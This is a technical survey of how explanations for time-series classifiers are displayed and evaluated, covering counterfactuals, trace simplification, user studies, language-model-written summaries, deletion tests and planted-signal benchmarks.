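A better default is a fixed scale that is symmetrical around zero, with a neutral colour for zero and the same limits on every chart, so that weak attributions look pale. One extreme example could make all the others pale, so a designer may need to cap the scale and mark scores beyond the cap. A fixed scale doesn't make two methods comparable if one measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution.

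### Contrasting examples

A contrasting example shows how a series could change so that the classifier would choose another class. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) introduced Native Guide, which uses an existing series from the other class as a guide for modifying the stretches that distinguish the classes. The chart usually overlays the original and modified series.

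Höllig and colleagues show both kinds of explanation for a heartbeat that a network classified as normal. The heat map marks the first section as the strongest evidence for "normal". The contrasting example shows that the class would change if the drop at the beginning were lower and a rise replaced the drop at the end. Unlike the heat map, this example can show a doctor what kind of change matters.

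Like deletion masks, contrasting examples can distinguish a network that needs both abnormal heartbeats for a diagnosis from one for which either is enough. But if both are needed, the chart may show only beat A removed, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that beat B is irrelevant. *Info-CELS* (2024) adds a strip of importance scores from 0 to 1 below the contrasting trace, so the user can see both the change and the time steps that the method scores as influential.

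### Simplified traces

Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, replace a series with a few straight lines. One of the algorithms they tested, Ramer–Douglas–Peucker, works as follows:

1. Draw a straight line from the first point to the last.
2. Find the point furthest from the line.
3. If its distance exceeds a chosen tolerance, keep that point and repeat the procedure on either side of it. Otherwise, keep only the two ends.

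They propose two measures. Complexity is the average share of time points that the algorithm keeps, and loyalty is the share of series that the classifier puts in the same class after simplification.

The series 2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 from the earlier examples shows the trade-off. With a tolerance of 1, the algorithm keeps steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8, which reproduces the series exactly with a complexity of 5/8. With a tolerance of 2, it keeps only steps 1, 4 and 8, and the spike becomes a wide triangle that rises by 1 per step. This simplification is not loyal, because a classifier that detects spikes by a rise of at least 2 between consecutive steps would no longer detect one.

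Loyalty can be high by chance when one class is much more common than the others. If a network classifies 90 of 100 traces as healthy, and all 100 as healthy after simplification, loyalty is 90 per cent even though simplification has removed every sign of disease. Marti-Perez and colleagues therefore also report loyalty corrected for chance agreement. The corrected score would be 0 in this example.

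Four simplification algorithms were tested with convolutional networks on 28 UCR datasets. The best one needed, on average, 12 per cent of the points for a loyalty of 80 per cent and 22 per cent for a loyalty of 95 per cent. It looks for the best possible set of lines and is too slow for very long series. Ramer–Douglas–Peucker came close, needing 12 and 26 per cent of the points. Simplification worked best on regular, repetitive series. In one dataset of arm movements by older and younger people, two straight lines were enough for a loyalty of 95 per cent.

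Marti-Perez and colleagues conclude that simplified traces are much better for interpretation than the originals, but they tested this with the language model GPT-4.1 rather than people. They showed the model four simplified examples of each class and asked it to predict the network's decisions on other simplified series. Its best accuracy averaged 82 per cent, with 39 per cent of the points kept, and it usually did worse with the full series or with very few lines. The 82 per cent is somewhat optimistic because they chose the best level of simplification for each dataset after seeing the results.

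High loyalty means that the rough shape is enough for the decision. It does not show which lines the network relied on, or that the network classified the simplified series for the same reason as the original.

### Tests with people

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar et al. (2020) asked people to compare explanations of decisions about images, text, audio and sensor data. Participants preferred explanations by example for everything except text, where they preferred highlighted words. According to a NeurIPS review of the paper, the study had about 500 participants and its data included heart traces. These preferences don't show whether examples help people understand a classifier.

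Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured understanding more directly. They showed 200 participants artificial traces with a heat strip behind the line and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would choose class A or B. The correct answer depended on whether a particular 30-step stretch of the 200-step trace contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the trace had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heat strip to find the right stretch.

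Each participant saw heat strips of only one quality level, covering 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the correct stretch. They practised on 20 traces with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
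| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 | not given here |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Moderately misplaced highlighting reduced most participants' performance to near chance. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent accuracy was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small improvements in an explanation help users.

Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. A heat strip shows where to look without identifying the pattern there. Across all groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the trace, when asked what pattern the AI used.

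People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings were related to their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, and even then not strongly, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that a display works.

Baer and colleagues had no group without a heat strip, so they could not measure how much the strips helped overall. They also deliberately chose an abstract task, so participants could not interpret a highlighted stretch using domain knowledge, as a cardiologist could.

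Another approach shows users a selection of cases that represents a model's behaviour. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, choose cases that are important and varied. They report that in a user study on stock prediction, which compared the two leading ways of choosing cases, participants who saw their selection understood the model's overall behaviour better. The study concerns a forecasting model as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations of single decisions.

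There is even less evidence that contrasting examples improve human decisions. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of methods for generating such examples for time-series classifiers, still lists studies of this question as future work.

### Written summaries

A written explanation can state the channel, time and direction of an effect, which a user might misread on a chart. But if a language model writes the explanation, it can add errors.

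Pourghasem (2025), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, found several errors in explanations that a language model wrote from attribution scores. When given all the scores, the model described some that were close to zero as important. When given background on the motion sensors, it treated scores as sensor readings, and explained one decision by a "strong upward acceleration" when only the attribution score was high. Giving the model only the influential scores and forbidding claims about the movement itself largely solved these problems. The explanations still took little account of whether scores were positive or negative.

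Twelve participants then compared these texts with ones that a program had written from a fixed template, and preferred the language model's text in 78 per cent of responses. The template could only repeat the attribution scores, so its text was faithful to them by design. The nine participants with little knowledge of explanation methods still rated it as less faithful than the language model's text, apparently because the language model's text was more fluent.

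In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) check such texts automatically. Their forecasting model, a set of decision trees rather than a deep network, predicts each stock's return for the next month from 30 characteristics. The language model receives the prediction, its Shapley values and each characteristic's overall importance over the past six months. It must list its factual claims alongside the text and cite an evidence number for each. A program then checks whether the cited evidence supports the claim.

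The researchers gave the language model progressively more ready-made calculations. These are the results for the largest model they tested, Qwen3-32B:

| Evidence given | Supported claims | Correct claims about trends | Correct claims about changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of importance scores | 70% | 34% | 53% |
| Plus calculated trends | 90% | 99% | 57% |
| Plus calculated changes in ranking | 99.6% | 93% | 100% |
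| Plus similar past periods | 99% | 90% | 100% |

Much of the improvement came from giving the model the facts that the program later checked. This is still a good reason to leave arithmetic to ordinary software. However, the program checks the list of claims, not the text, and it compares the claims with the Shapley values, which may misrepresent the forecasting model.

Ten people interested in investing rated the texts as more useful when they included similar past periods, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.2. But returns after those periods predicted the next month's return hardly better than returns after randomly chosen periods, with average errors of 0.0400 and 0.0404 in the setting that Kim and colleagues selected. The added history may have made the texts more persuasive without making them more informative.

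*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations improve decisions about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers instead of people. The explanations did not significantly improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the models' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with one about a different week, although the increase with the wrong week's explanation narrowly missed statistical significance.

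In another task, the researchers altered the inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. The readers recognised 30 per cent of these cases without a text and 15 per cent with one. With a text, they were also slightly more likely to accept the normal forecasts, so the texts seem to have made them more trusting in general. The texts accurately described the attributions for the altered inputs, which shows that a faithful explanation can make a bad prediction more convincing. People may react differently, and both language models are old by the standards of late 2026.

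Language models could also check explanations that other models write. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 artificial series, each with a correct, a partly correct and an incorrect description. The models picked the correct description in 41 to 84 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When they wrote descriptions, only 13 to 38 per cent were correct.

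When the language models graded one description at a time, their accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 per cent, and three of the six were right less than half the time. The paper's conclusion that language models are reliable judges is therefore too generous, though stronger models may do better. A more basic problem is that the descriptions concern the data and not a classifier's decision. A judge that sees only the series can confirm that a spike occurred on day 12, but it needs the attribution scores to check whether a text reports them correctly, and access to the classifier to test whether the scores are faithful.

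### What a display should state

The chart of the ten stock windows could have this caption: "Colours show how much each window contributed to the score for 'rise', compared with a month of no change. Orange windows raised the score and blue windows lowered it. Full colour means 1.0 on every chart. Scores varied by about 0.1 between repeated runs."

Without the baseline, a user cannot tell whether a neutral window had no effect or merely resembled an average month. A user who doesn't know the target class might read evidence for "rise" as evidence for "rise" over "fall". The fixed scale lets users compare months, and the colour key shows which evidence supports the prediction and which opposes it. Blue and orange are safer than the red and green that CLEAR-Trade uses for the dominant class, since many colour-blind people confuse red and green. One of Pourghasem's 12 participants had trouble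 with the charts because of colour blindness.

Users can tell from the variation between runs which score differences to ignore. With a variation of 0.1, they can rank window 7 above window 8, but not window 3 above window 5. If the variation were 0.5, even the sign of window 8's score would be uncertain, and the chart should show that window in grey.

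## Checking an explanation by deleting windows

Even when a caption clearly explains the colours, the scores behind them may misrepresent the network. The usual check is a deletion test, which replaces the highest-scoring parts of the series and records how the network's output changes.

### The degradation score

Almost any damage to a series can lower the probability of the predicted class, so a fall after deleting the highest-scored steps proves little by itself. The degradation score therefore compares two orders of deletion:

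1. Replace the time steps one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and record the probability of the predicted class each time.
2. Go back to the original series and do the same starting with the lowest attribution.
3. Subtract the first set of probabilities from the second and average the differences.

If H_i and L_i are the probabilities after i replacements in the highest-first and lowest-first orders, and m is the number of replacements, the score is:

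DS = (1/m) × Σ (L_i − H_i)

The score lies between −1 and 1. A score near 0 means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the steps marked as unimportant mattered more.

Suppose a network gives a series of five steps a probability of 0.9. Replacing steps 1 to 5 individually lowers the probability by 0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 respectively, regardless of which other steps have been replaced. A correct attribution ranks the steps 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 from highest to lowest.

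| Steps replaced | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, highest first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability, lowest first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The differences add up to 2, so the degradation score is 0.4. An attribution that also puts step 3 first but reverses the order of the other four scores only 0.12.

No ranking can score above 0.4 in this example, so a score well below 1 does not necessarily mean the explanation is bad. The score also depends on when the test stops. The correct ranking would score 0.5 if the test stopped after two replacements. Comparisons between scores are therefore fair only when the network, data, replacement values and stopping point are the same.

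The test keeps earlier steps replaced as it replaces more, so it can detect redundant evidence that deleting each window separately would miss. In the earlier A/B/C network, where A or B alone is enough, ranking both above the irrelevant window C gives a degradation score of 0.13, while ranking C above B gives 0.

A related check, the insertion test, starts with a fully replaced series and restores the highest-scored steps first. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that this produces the same series as deleting the lowest-scored steps first, but in reverse order, if both tests use the same replacement. Running both adds information only if the replacements differ, as they usually do in image research, where deletion uses zeros and insertion uses a blur.

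A high degradation score is good evidence of a faithful explanation only under four assumptions:

- A replaced step carries no information about the class.
- The output changes because information is missing, not because the altered series looks odd to the network.
- The effect of replacing several steps together reflects their individual importance.
- The average over many series also holds for the decision that the user wants to understand.

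### Replacements that favour one class

The toy stock model predicts "rise" for a month with no change at all, so replacing days with "no change" does not make them neutral. Replacing every day in a month always switches a "fall" prediction to "rise" but leaves a "rise" prediction unchanged. The deletion test could therefore make attributions look better for one class than for the other even if they were equally good.

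Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for such differences in four UCR datasets: FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices. They trained a residual network and InceptionTime on each and explained 300 test series per class with five methods: simple gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and occlusion. The deletion test replaced 2 per cent of the steps at a time until it had replaced half the series. It used six kinds of replacement, including zeros, noise and the average of the preceding values, as well as a range of constants.

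The researchers also propose a penalty for differences between classes. With two classes, the corrected score is:

DS_c = DS − α × ½ |DS_1 − DS_0|

DS is the average over all series, DS_1 and DS_0 are the averages for each class, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When both classes have the same number of series and α = 1, the corrected score is the lower of the two class scores. For example, if the test works perfectly for one class (a score of 1) and not at all for the other (0), the average of 0.5 looks acceptable, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.

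These are the results for occlusion scores when the test replaced values with zeros:

| Dataset | Residual network: average | Corrected | InceptionTime: average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.278 | 0.016 |
| ElectricDevices | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.162 |

On the first three datasets, almost all of the apparent success came from one class. For InceptionTime on FordA, the figures imply class scores of about 0.41 and 0.

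ElectricDevices seems less affected, but it has seven classes, so the penalty averages the differences over all pairs of classes. If the test worked perfectly for six classes and not at all for the seventh, the average would be 0.86 and the corrected score would still be 0.71. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging may hide problems.

The choice of replacement could reverse the result. For the residual network on Wafer, the same occlusion scores got 0.329 when the test used averages of the preceding values, 0.138 with zeros and −0.164 with noise, a result that on its own would have suggested the explanations were backwards.

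Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with one of the classes. Their tests with constants support this. On the two Ford datasets, the corrected scores were often best with a constant of 0.5, while negative constants generally led to negative scores. The same effect might explain an older result by Schlegel and Keim, who tried 16 kinds of replacement and found that at most 60 per cent of the series changed class on most datasets.

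But a low score for one class can also be correct. If "healthy" means that a heart trace contains no abnormal beat, deleting any part of a healthy trace still leaves it without one, so the probability of "healthy" hardly changes, however good the attribution is. The attributions may also be worse for one class, but deletion scores are a poor way to tell. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) found at most weak correlations between deletion scores and agreement with known signal positions.

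The penalty lowers the score in all these cases, so it is better as a warning than as a correction. Reporting a separate score for each class gives more information and takes no extra computation. Running the network on a series made entirely of replacement values also helps. If the network confidently assigns that series to one class, deletion will be a weak test for series in that class.

In these experiments, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP usually had the highest average scores, while simple gradients often scored below zero. This is partly because occlusion computes its scores with the same operation the test uses, whereas gradients measure sensitivity.

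### Missing information or an odd input

Replacing a window with zeros or noise can create artificial jumps, which can lower the network's confidence by themselves. Comparing two orders of deletion helps only if both orders produce equally strange inputs. Many attribution methods give high scores to the peaks of a wave, and replacing peaks may well create larger jumps than replacing values near zero.

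One solution is to remove the highest-scored time steps and retrain the network. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The method replaces the highest-scored parts of both the training and test data, trains a new network on the modified data and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network's training data contains the same kind of replacements, they are no longer unusual at test time.

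However, the new network may not rely on the same evidence as the original. Suppose the original network uses only the first of two abnormal heartbeats, although both identify the disease equally well. A faithful attribution marks the first beat. When that beat is deleted, the new network learns to use the second one. Accuracy stays the same, so the faithful attribution fails the test. *Evaluation of Post-hoc Interpretability Methods in Time-Series Classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) points out that retraining therefore measures how much class information is left in the data.

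The InterpretTime method prepares the network for the deletion test before explaining it. In each training batch, the method replaces a random share of the values, up to 80 per cent, with noise in blocks of up to seven time steps. The deletion test later uses the same kind of noise, so the network has already learned to handle it.

InterpretTime measures the relative fall in the predicted class's probability while it replaces more and more of the steps with positive scores, from the highest down. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as 0.5. The area under this curve, which Turbé and colleagues call AUCS̃_top, is larger if the probability falls early. A second measure combines it with the area for lowest-first deletion:

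F1S̃ = top × (1 − bottom) / (top + 1 − bottom)

The formula leaves out the factor of 2 in the usual F1 score, so even perfect areas of 1 and 0 give only 0.5.

Turbé and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three networks and three datasets. The table shows the area under the highest-first curve for heart traces. DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT with averaging over several baselines.

| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
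|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random order | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Sampled Shapley values were best or joint best in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but they took the most computation. KernelSHAP did about as well as a random order on the heart traces. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the difference probably comes from KernelSHAP's estimation errors when it has to score many individual values.

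A deletion result is hard to interpret without a random baseline. For the transformer on an artificial dataset, deleting windows in random order gave 0.407, which would look like success on the heart traces.

Training with noise removes much of the problem with odd inputs, but Turbé and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that a fall in the output can no longer come from a distribution shift. The training noise covers random blocks, while the test removes the time steps that the attribution marks as important. These may be scattered single steps or one long stretch, and removing them may leave a pattern that random gaps rarely produce.

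Training with gaps also changes the network being explained. The network may learn to rely on several pieces of evidence, because any one of them may be missing. The test then evaluates explanations of this network, not the one ordinary training would have produced. It is unclear how much this matters, but training choices can strongly affect the results. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) trained networks on FordA with different methods of reducing overfitting. The networks' accuracy differed by no more than about 1 per cent, but their explanations got very different faithfulness scores.

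Training with noise means replacing a classifier that is already in use. To avoid this, Papadeas and colleagues skip the noise training and repeat the deletion test with four kinds of replacement for the deleted windows. If the ranking of methods is the same with all four, it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them, though all four may still create odd inputs.

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) also uses several replacements, but it measures the fall in accuracy on a committee of other classifiers, called referees, trained on the original training data. A large fall shows that the highlighted steps matter to good classifiers in general, which is useful for learning about the data. However, the test cannot show that the original network relied on a faulty electrode if the referees do not use that electrode's signal.

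| Test | Network that makes the predictions | Most likely meaning of a large fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | The network being explained | It lost evidence, or the input looked odd |
| Retraining after removal | A new network | The remaining data hold less class information |
| Training with noise | The network being explained, after special training | It lost evidence |
| Referee classifiers | Other networks or models | The steps matter to classifiers in general |

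### Ranking steps and measuring their effects

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying the largest score by ten would not change it. Turbé and colleagues also test whether the sizes of the scores are right. They divide the positive scores of the removed steps by the sum of all positive scores, and compare this share with the share of the total fall in probability that removing those steps causes. In the five-step example, step 3 has an effect of 0.4 out of 0.7, so removing it causes 57 per cent of the total fall. A well-calibrated attribution gives it 57 per cent of the sum of positive scores.

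None of the six methods consistently matched this standard. Turbé and colleagues conclude that a score of 0.1 out of a total of 1 need not account for 10 per cent of the prediction, and that the scores are more useful as a ranking. This is a good reason to be careful with displays where users compare shades of colour. But some mismatch is unavoidable when evidence is redundant, as in the A/B/C network, where removing A first causes none of the fall.

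The ranking can still lead to useful discoveries. Turbé and colleagues applied the sampled Shapley values to a transformer that detects right bundle branch block. The highest scores fell on a compact region that cardiologists also look at, but almost all of them were in a single lead. The usual diagnostic criteria involve other leads as well. A hospital might want to know this before using the transformer on recordings where that lead is noisy.

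### Effects that cancel

Deleting several steps together can hide their effects. Suppose a network gives a series a probability of 0.7. Step P raises the probability by 0.2 and step Q lowers it by 0.2, while R and S each raise it by 0.05. An attribution that ranks steps by the size of their effect puts P and Q first, but removing both leaves the probability at 0.7. Removing R and S lowers it to 0.6, so an attribution that puts them first appears better.

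Jang and colleagues, who developed TIMING, argue that this has given an unfair advantage to methods whose highest scores all point in the same direction. They propose the cumulative prediction difference, or CPD, which adds up the change after every single replacement:

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

Here x_k is the series after replacing the k values with the largest absolute attributions. F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. With two classes, a change of 0.2 in one probability comes with an opposite change in the other, so the sum is 0.4. Removing P and then Q gives a CPD of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while removing R and then S gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

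The companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), uses the same sum but starts with the smallest attributions. It should be low, because replacing unimportant values should hardly affect the output at any point.

Jang and colleagues compared the old and new measures on a recurrent network that predicts deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III patient records. The middle column shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after the test replaced 10 per cent of the values at once.

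| Method | Unchanged predictions (lower is better) | CPD over 50 values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| ExtrMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The signed version of integrated gradients removes the strongest evidence for the prediction first, while the unsigned version first removes the values with the largest effects in either direction. Changing the order alone moved integrated gradients from behind ExtrMask to well ahead of it on the old measure. On CPD, both versions beat all three recent mask-learning methods, and the unsigned version scored 0.342 against 0.204 for ExtrMask.

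Integrated gradients also had a higher CPD than ExtrMask on five further datasets, including motion and brain recordings. This weakens the evidence for learned masks from earlier deletion tests. The CPP results also weaken it, because replacing values that the mask-learning methods had marked as unimportant could still change the predictions considerably. Jang and colleagues found that these methods tend to give a score of zero to evidence against the prediction.

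Ignoring such evidence is a fault only if the user wants to know about it. A doctor who asks what supports a diagnosis may prefer a method that leaves out the evidence against it. ExtrMask scored 0.234 and unsigned integrated gradients 0.001 on a measure of how far the class probability falls when 20 per cent of the values are removed together. The two measures define importance differently, and a method scores better on the one whose definition it shares.

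The choice of replacement value also affects the comparison. Integrated gradients and TIMING use zero as their baseline, and the CPD figures in the table come from a test that replaces values with zeros. With averages instead, the CPD over 50 values dropped to 0.172 for integrated gradients and 0.177 for TIMING, so TIMING's lead almost disappeared. A longer test on the same patient records replaced 10 per cent of the values with averages. Gradient SHAP and TIMING both scored 0.250, and integrated gradients scored 0.243, still well ahead of ExtrMask's 0.154.

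Jang and colleagues warn that researchers can inflate CPD by using the attributions' signs to choose the order in which steps are removed. Suppose two steps each raise a class score by 2 and two others each lower it by 2, so that the network gives each of two classes a probability of 50 per cent. Removing both supporting steps and then both opposing steps changes the first class's probability from 50 per cent to 12, 2, 12 and 50. Alternating between supporting and opposing steps changes it to 12, 50, 12 and 50. The CPD is 1.93 in the first order and 3.05 in the second, although both attributions identify the same four steps and all four effects have the same size.

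The inflation occurs because probabilities change most when the network is undecided, and alternating keeps returning it to that state. Sorting strictly by absolute value prevents deliberate manipulation, but a signed method may still alternate by chance. CPD corrects the cancellation problem but not the problems with replacement values, because it counts every change in the output, including changes caused by odd inputs.

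### Averages and single decisions

An average fall of 0.66 could mean that the probability drops by 0.66 in every series, or that it drops to zero in two thirds of the series and stays the same in the others. In the second case, a doctor who looks at one patient's explanation has a one-in-three chance of seeing a useless one.

Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, found a pattern close to the second case. They used DeepSHAP to explain a network trained on artificial data, then replaced the 15 per cent of values with the highest scores. The average relative fall was 0.66. In two of the four series they show, the fall was large and the highest scores clustered on the short wave that determined the class. In the other two, the scores were scattered over the whole series and replacing the highest-scoring values had almost no effect.

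Wei and colleagues describe the spread of the falls across all test series with two standard statistics. Skewness measures whether the distribution has a longer tail on one side, and is negative if most falls are large and a few are small. Excess kurtosis measures how peaked the distribution is and how heavy its tails are, compared with a normal distribution. If two thirds of the falls were 1 and the rest 0, the skewness would be about −0.7 and the excess kurtosis −1.5. One of the consistently good distributions in the paper has a skewness of −6.0 and an excess kurtosis of 36.8.

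These statistics can mislead on their own. KernelSHAP got a high kurtosis in some tests because its falls in probability all clustered near zero, meaning it failed consistently. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend checking the average first, and the spread only if the average is good. They also plot the whole distribution, which is easier to interpret. A user could learn even more from a simple number, such as the share of series in which the probability fell by less than a tenth.

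The evaluation covered six methods on 20 public datasets with three kinds of network. Methods with better averages were usually more consistent. One exception was a transformer on the artificial data, where DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and sampled Shapley values had similar averages but DeepSHAP was clearly the most consistent.

Even a good explanation can produce only a small fall in probability if the series is far from the decision boundary, because probabilities saturate there. With two classes, reducing the predicted class's logit lead by 1 lowers its probability from 73 to 50 per cent if the lead was 1, but only from 99.3 to 98.2 per cent if the lead was 5.

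Wei and colleagues tested this by training a transformer to give better-calibrated probabilities. The drops became more consistent, but the ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same. Distance from the decision boundary therefore explains some of the variation in the drops, but apparently not the differences between methods.

Differences between classes also explain some of it. In the experiments by Baer and colleagues, InceptionTime's degradation scores on FordB clustered around zero for one class, even with the better attribution methods, while many scores for the other class were clearly positive. This pattern would show up in results split by class but not in skewness and kurtosis computed over the whole dataset.

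For an important decision, a user can run the deletion test on the single series involved. Replacing 2 per cent of the steps at a time, up to half the series, takes 25 runs of the network for each of the two deletion orders, or 50 in total. The result still depends on the choice of replacement, but it applies to the patient in question.

### Random weights and repeatability

Some checks examine the explanation directly. Löffler and colleagues combined several of them with a deletion test and evaluated nine attribution methods by six measures:

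| Measure | What it compares | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity | Maps before and after randomising the network's weights | Different maps |
| Faithfulness | Outputs as high-scored steps disappear | A large fall |
| Class sensitivity | Maps for the most and least likely class | Different maps |
| Robustness | Maps before and after slight noise in the series | Similar maps |
| Stability | Maps for different series of the same class | Similar maps |
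| Localisation | The map and a labelled stretch of the series | High scores inside the stretch |

The random-weight check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This gradually removes everything the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change too. If the map stays the same, it probably reflects the shape of the series and would look equally convincing for an untrained network.

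Relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM often failed this check. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result of guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map. Simple gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP passed consistently.

Passing the random-weight check is only a minimum requirement. A map of random numbers also passes, because each new map differs from the last. In one experiment on FordB, random maps scored 0.57 for faithfulness, which Löffler and colleagues consider high enough to cast doubt on the other methods' faithfulness scores. A method that drew the same map for every series would be perfectly robust and stable but would fail the random-weight check, so the measures are informative only in combination.

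Robustness and stability scores also depend on the network's behaviour. If slight noise changes how the network reaches its output, a faithful map should change too. Two patients can have the same disease for different reasons, so their maps need not match. The stability measure aligns the maps by dynamic time warping before comparing them, to avoid penalising differences in timing, but it still assumes that every series in a class contains similar evidence in a similar order. Löffler and colleagues found that stability depended heavily on the dataset and advise against comparing it between datasets.

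In the researchers' experiments, the six measures were almost uncorrelated, and no method passed every check on all the datasets. LIME did well on the random-weight check, but its explanations changed too much when the researchers added noise to the series. Relevance propagation was fairly robust to noise but not sensitive enough to the network's weights.

Even the two versions of the deletion test gave different results. Grad-CAM did best when the test replaced individual high-scored steps, but comparatively badly when it replaced an unbroken stretch around the highest score. If a chart shows the user whole windows, it makes sense for the test to delete whole windows too.

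Löffler and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and running a random-weight test first, because a stable map explains nothing if it shows something the network did not use. This order seems right, and it matters more as researchers begin to optimise explanations for deletion tests. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce image explanations that maximise the area under the insertion curve. On average, its explanations were more faithful than those of competing methods on insertion and deletion measures. They also passed a random-weight test and changed little when the input changed slightly.

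The results on the other checks are better evidence for this method than its success on the curves it was designed to optimise. A similar network trained for time series could learn to highlight the steps whose replacement most disrupts the classifier's output, whether or not they contain evidence for the class. A deletion test would be fairer if its replacement values had not been used in training.

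## Checking an explanation against planted signals

Deletion tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows the right explanation for a real heart trace. In a planted-signal test, researchers avoid this problem by placing the evidence in artificial series themselves, then checking whether an explanation finds it.

### How the test works

A typical test has four steps:

1. Generate a background for every series, such as random noise.
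2. Add a signal that depends on the class, usually at a random position, and record which time steps it covers.
3. Train a classifier and confirm that it is accurate on new series.
4. Compute an attribution for each test series and compare it with the recorded positions.

Precision is the share of marked steps that belong to the signal, and recall is the share of signal steps that the attribution marks. Suppose a ten-step series has a signal at steps 4, 5 and 6, and an attribution ranks step 5 highest, followed by steps 4, 9 and 6.

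| Steps marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5, 4, 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5, 4, 9, 6 | 0.75 | 1 |

The area under the curve of precision against recall is about 0.90 here. A perfect ranking has an area of 1. A random ranking has, on average, an area close to the share of steps that belong to the signal, which is 0.3 in this example. Long signals therefore get higher scores by chance, and Baer and colleagues correct for this:

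corrected area = (area − signal share) / (1 − signal share)

Correcting for chance reduces an area of 0.6 to 0.5 if the signal covers 20 per cent of the series, and to 0.33 if it covers 40 per cent. A corrected area of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative one is worse.

### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the first systematic test of this kind on series with many channels in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They combined seven kinds of background with ten signal layouts to make 70 datasets. Each series has 50 time steps and 50 channels, or 2,500 values. In the basic layout, they raised a rectangular block of values by 1 for one class and lowered it by 1 for the other. Other layouts move the block, shrink it from over 35 per cent of the values to under 10 per cent, or confine the signal to a few time steps or channels.

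They trained two long short-term memory networks, a convolutional network and a transformer, and kept only networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate. They then compared random scores with those from ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values.

The methods often found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every channel at those steps. In the stock table, this would mean finding the right day but marking all four prices and the volume when only the volume mattered. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method, and many maps were hardly better than random scores.

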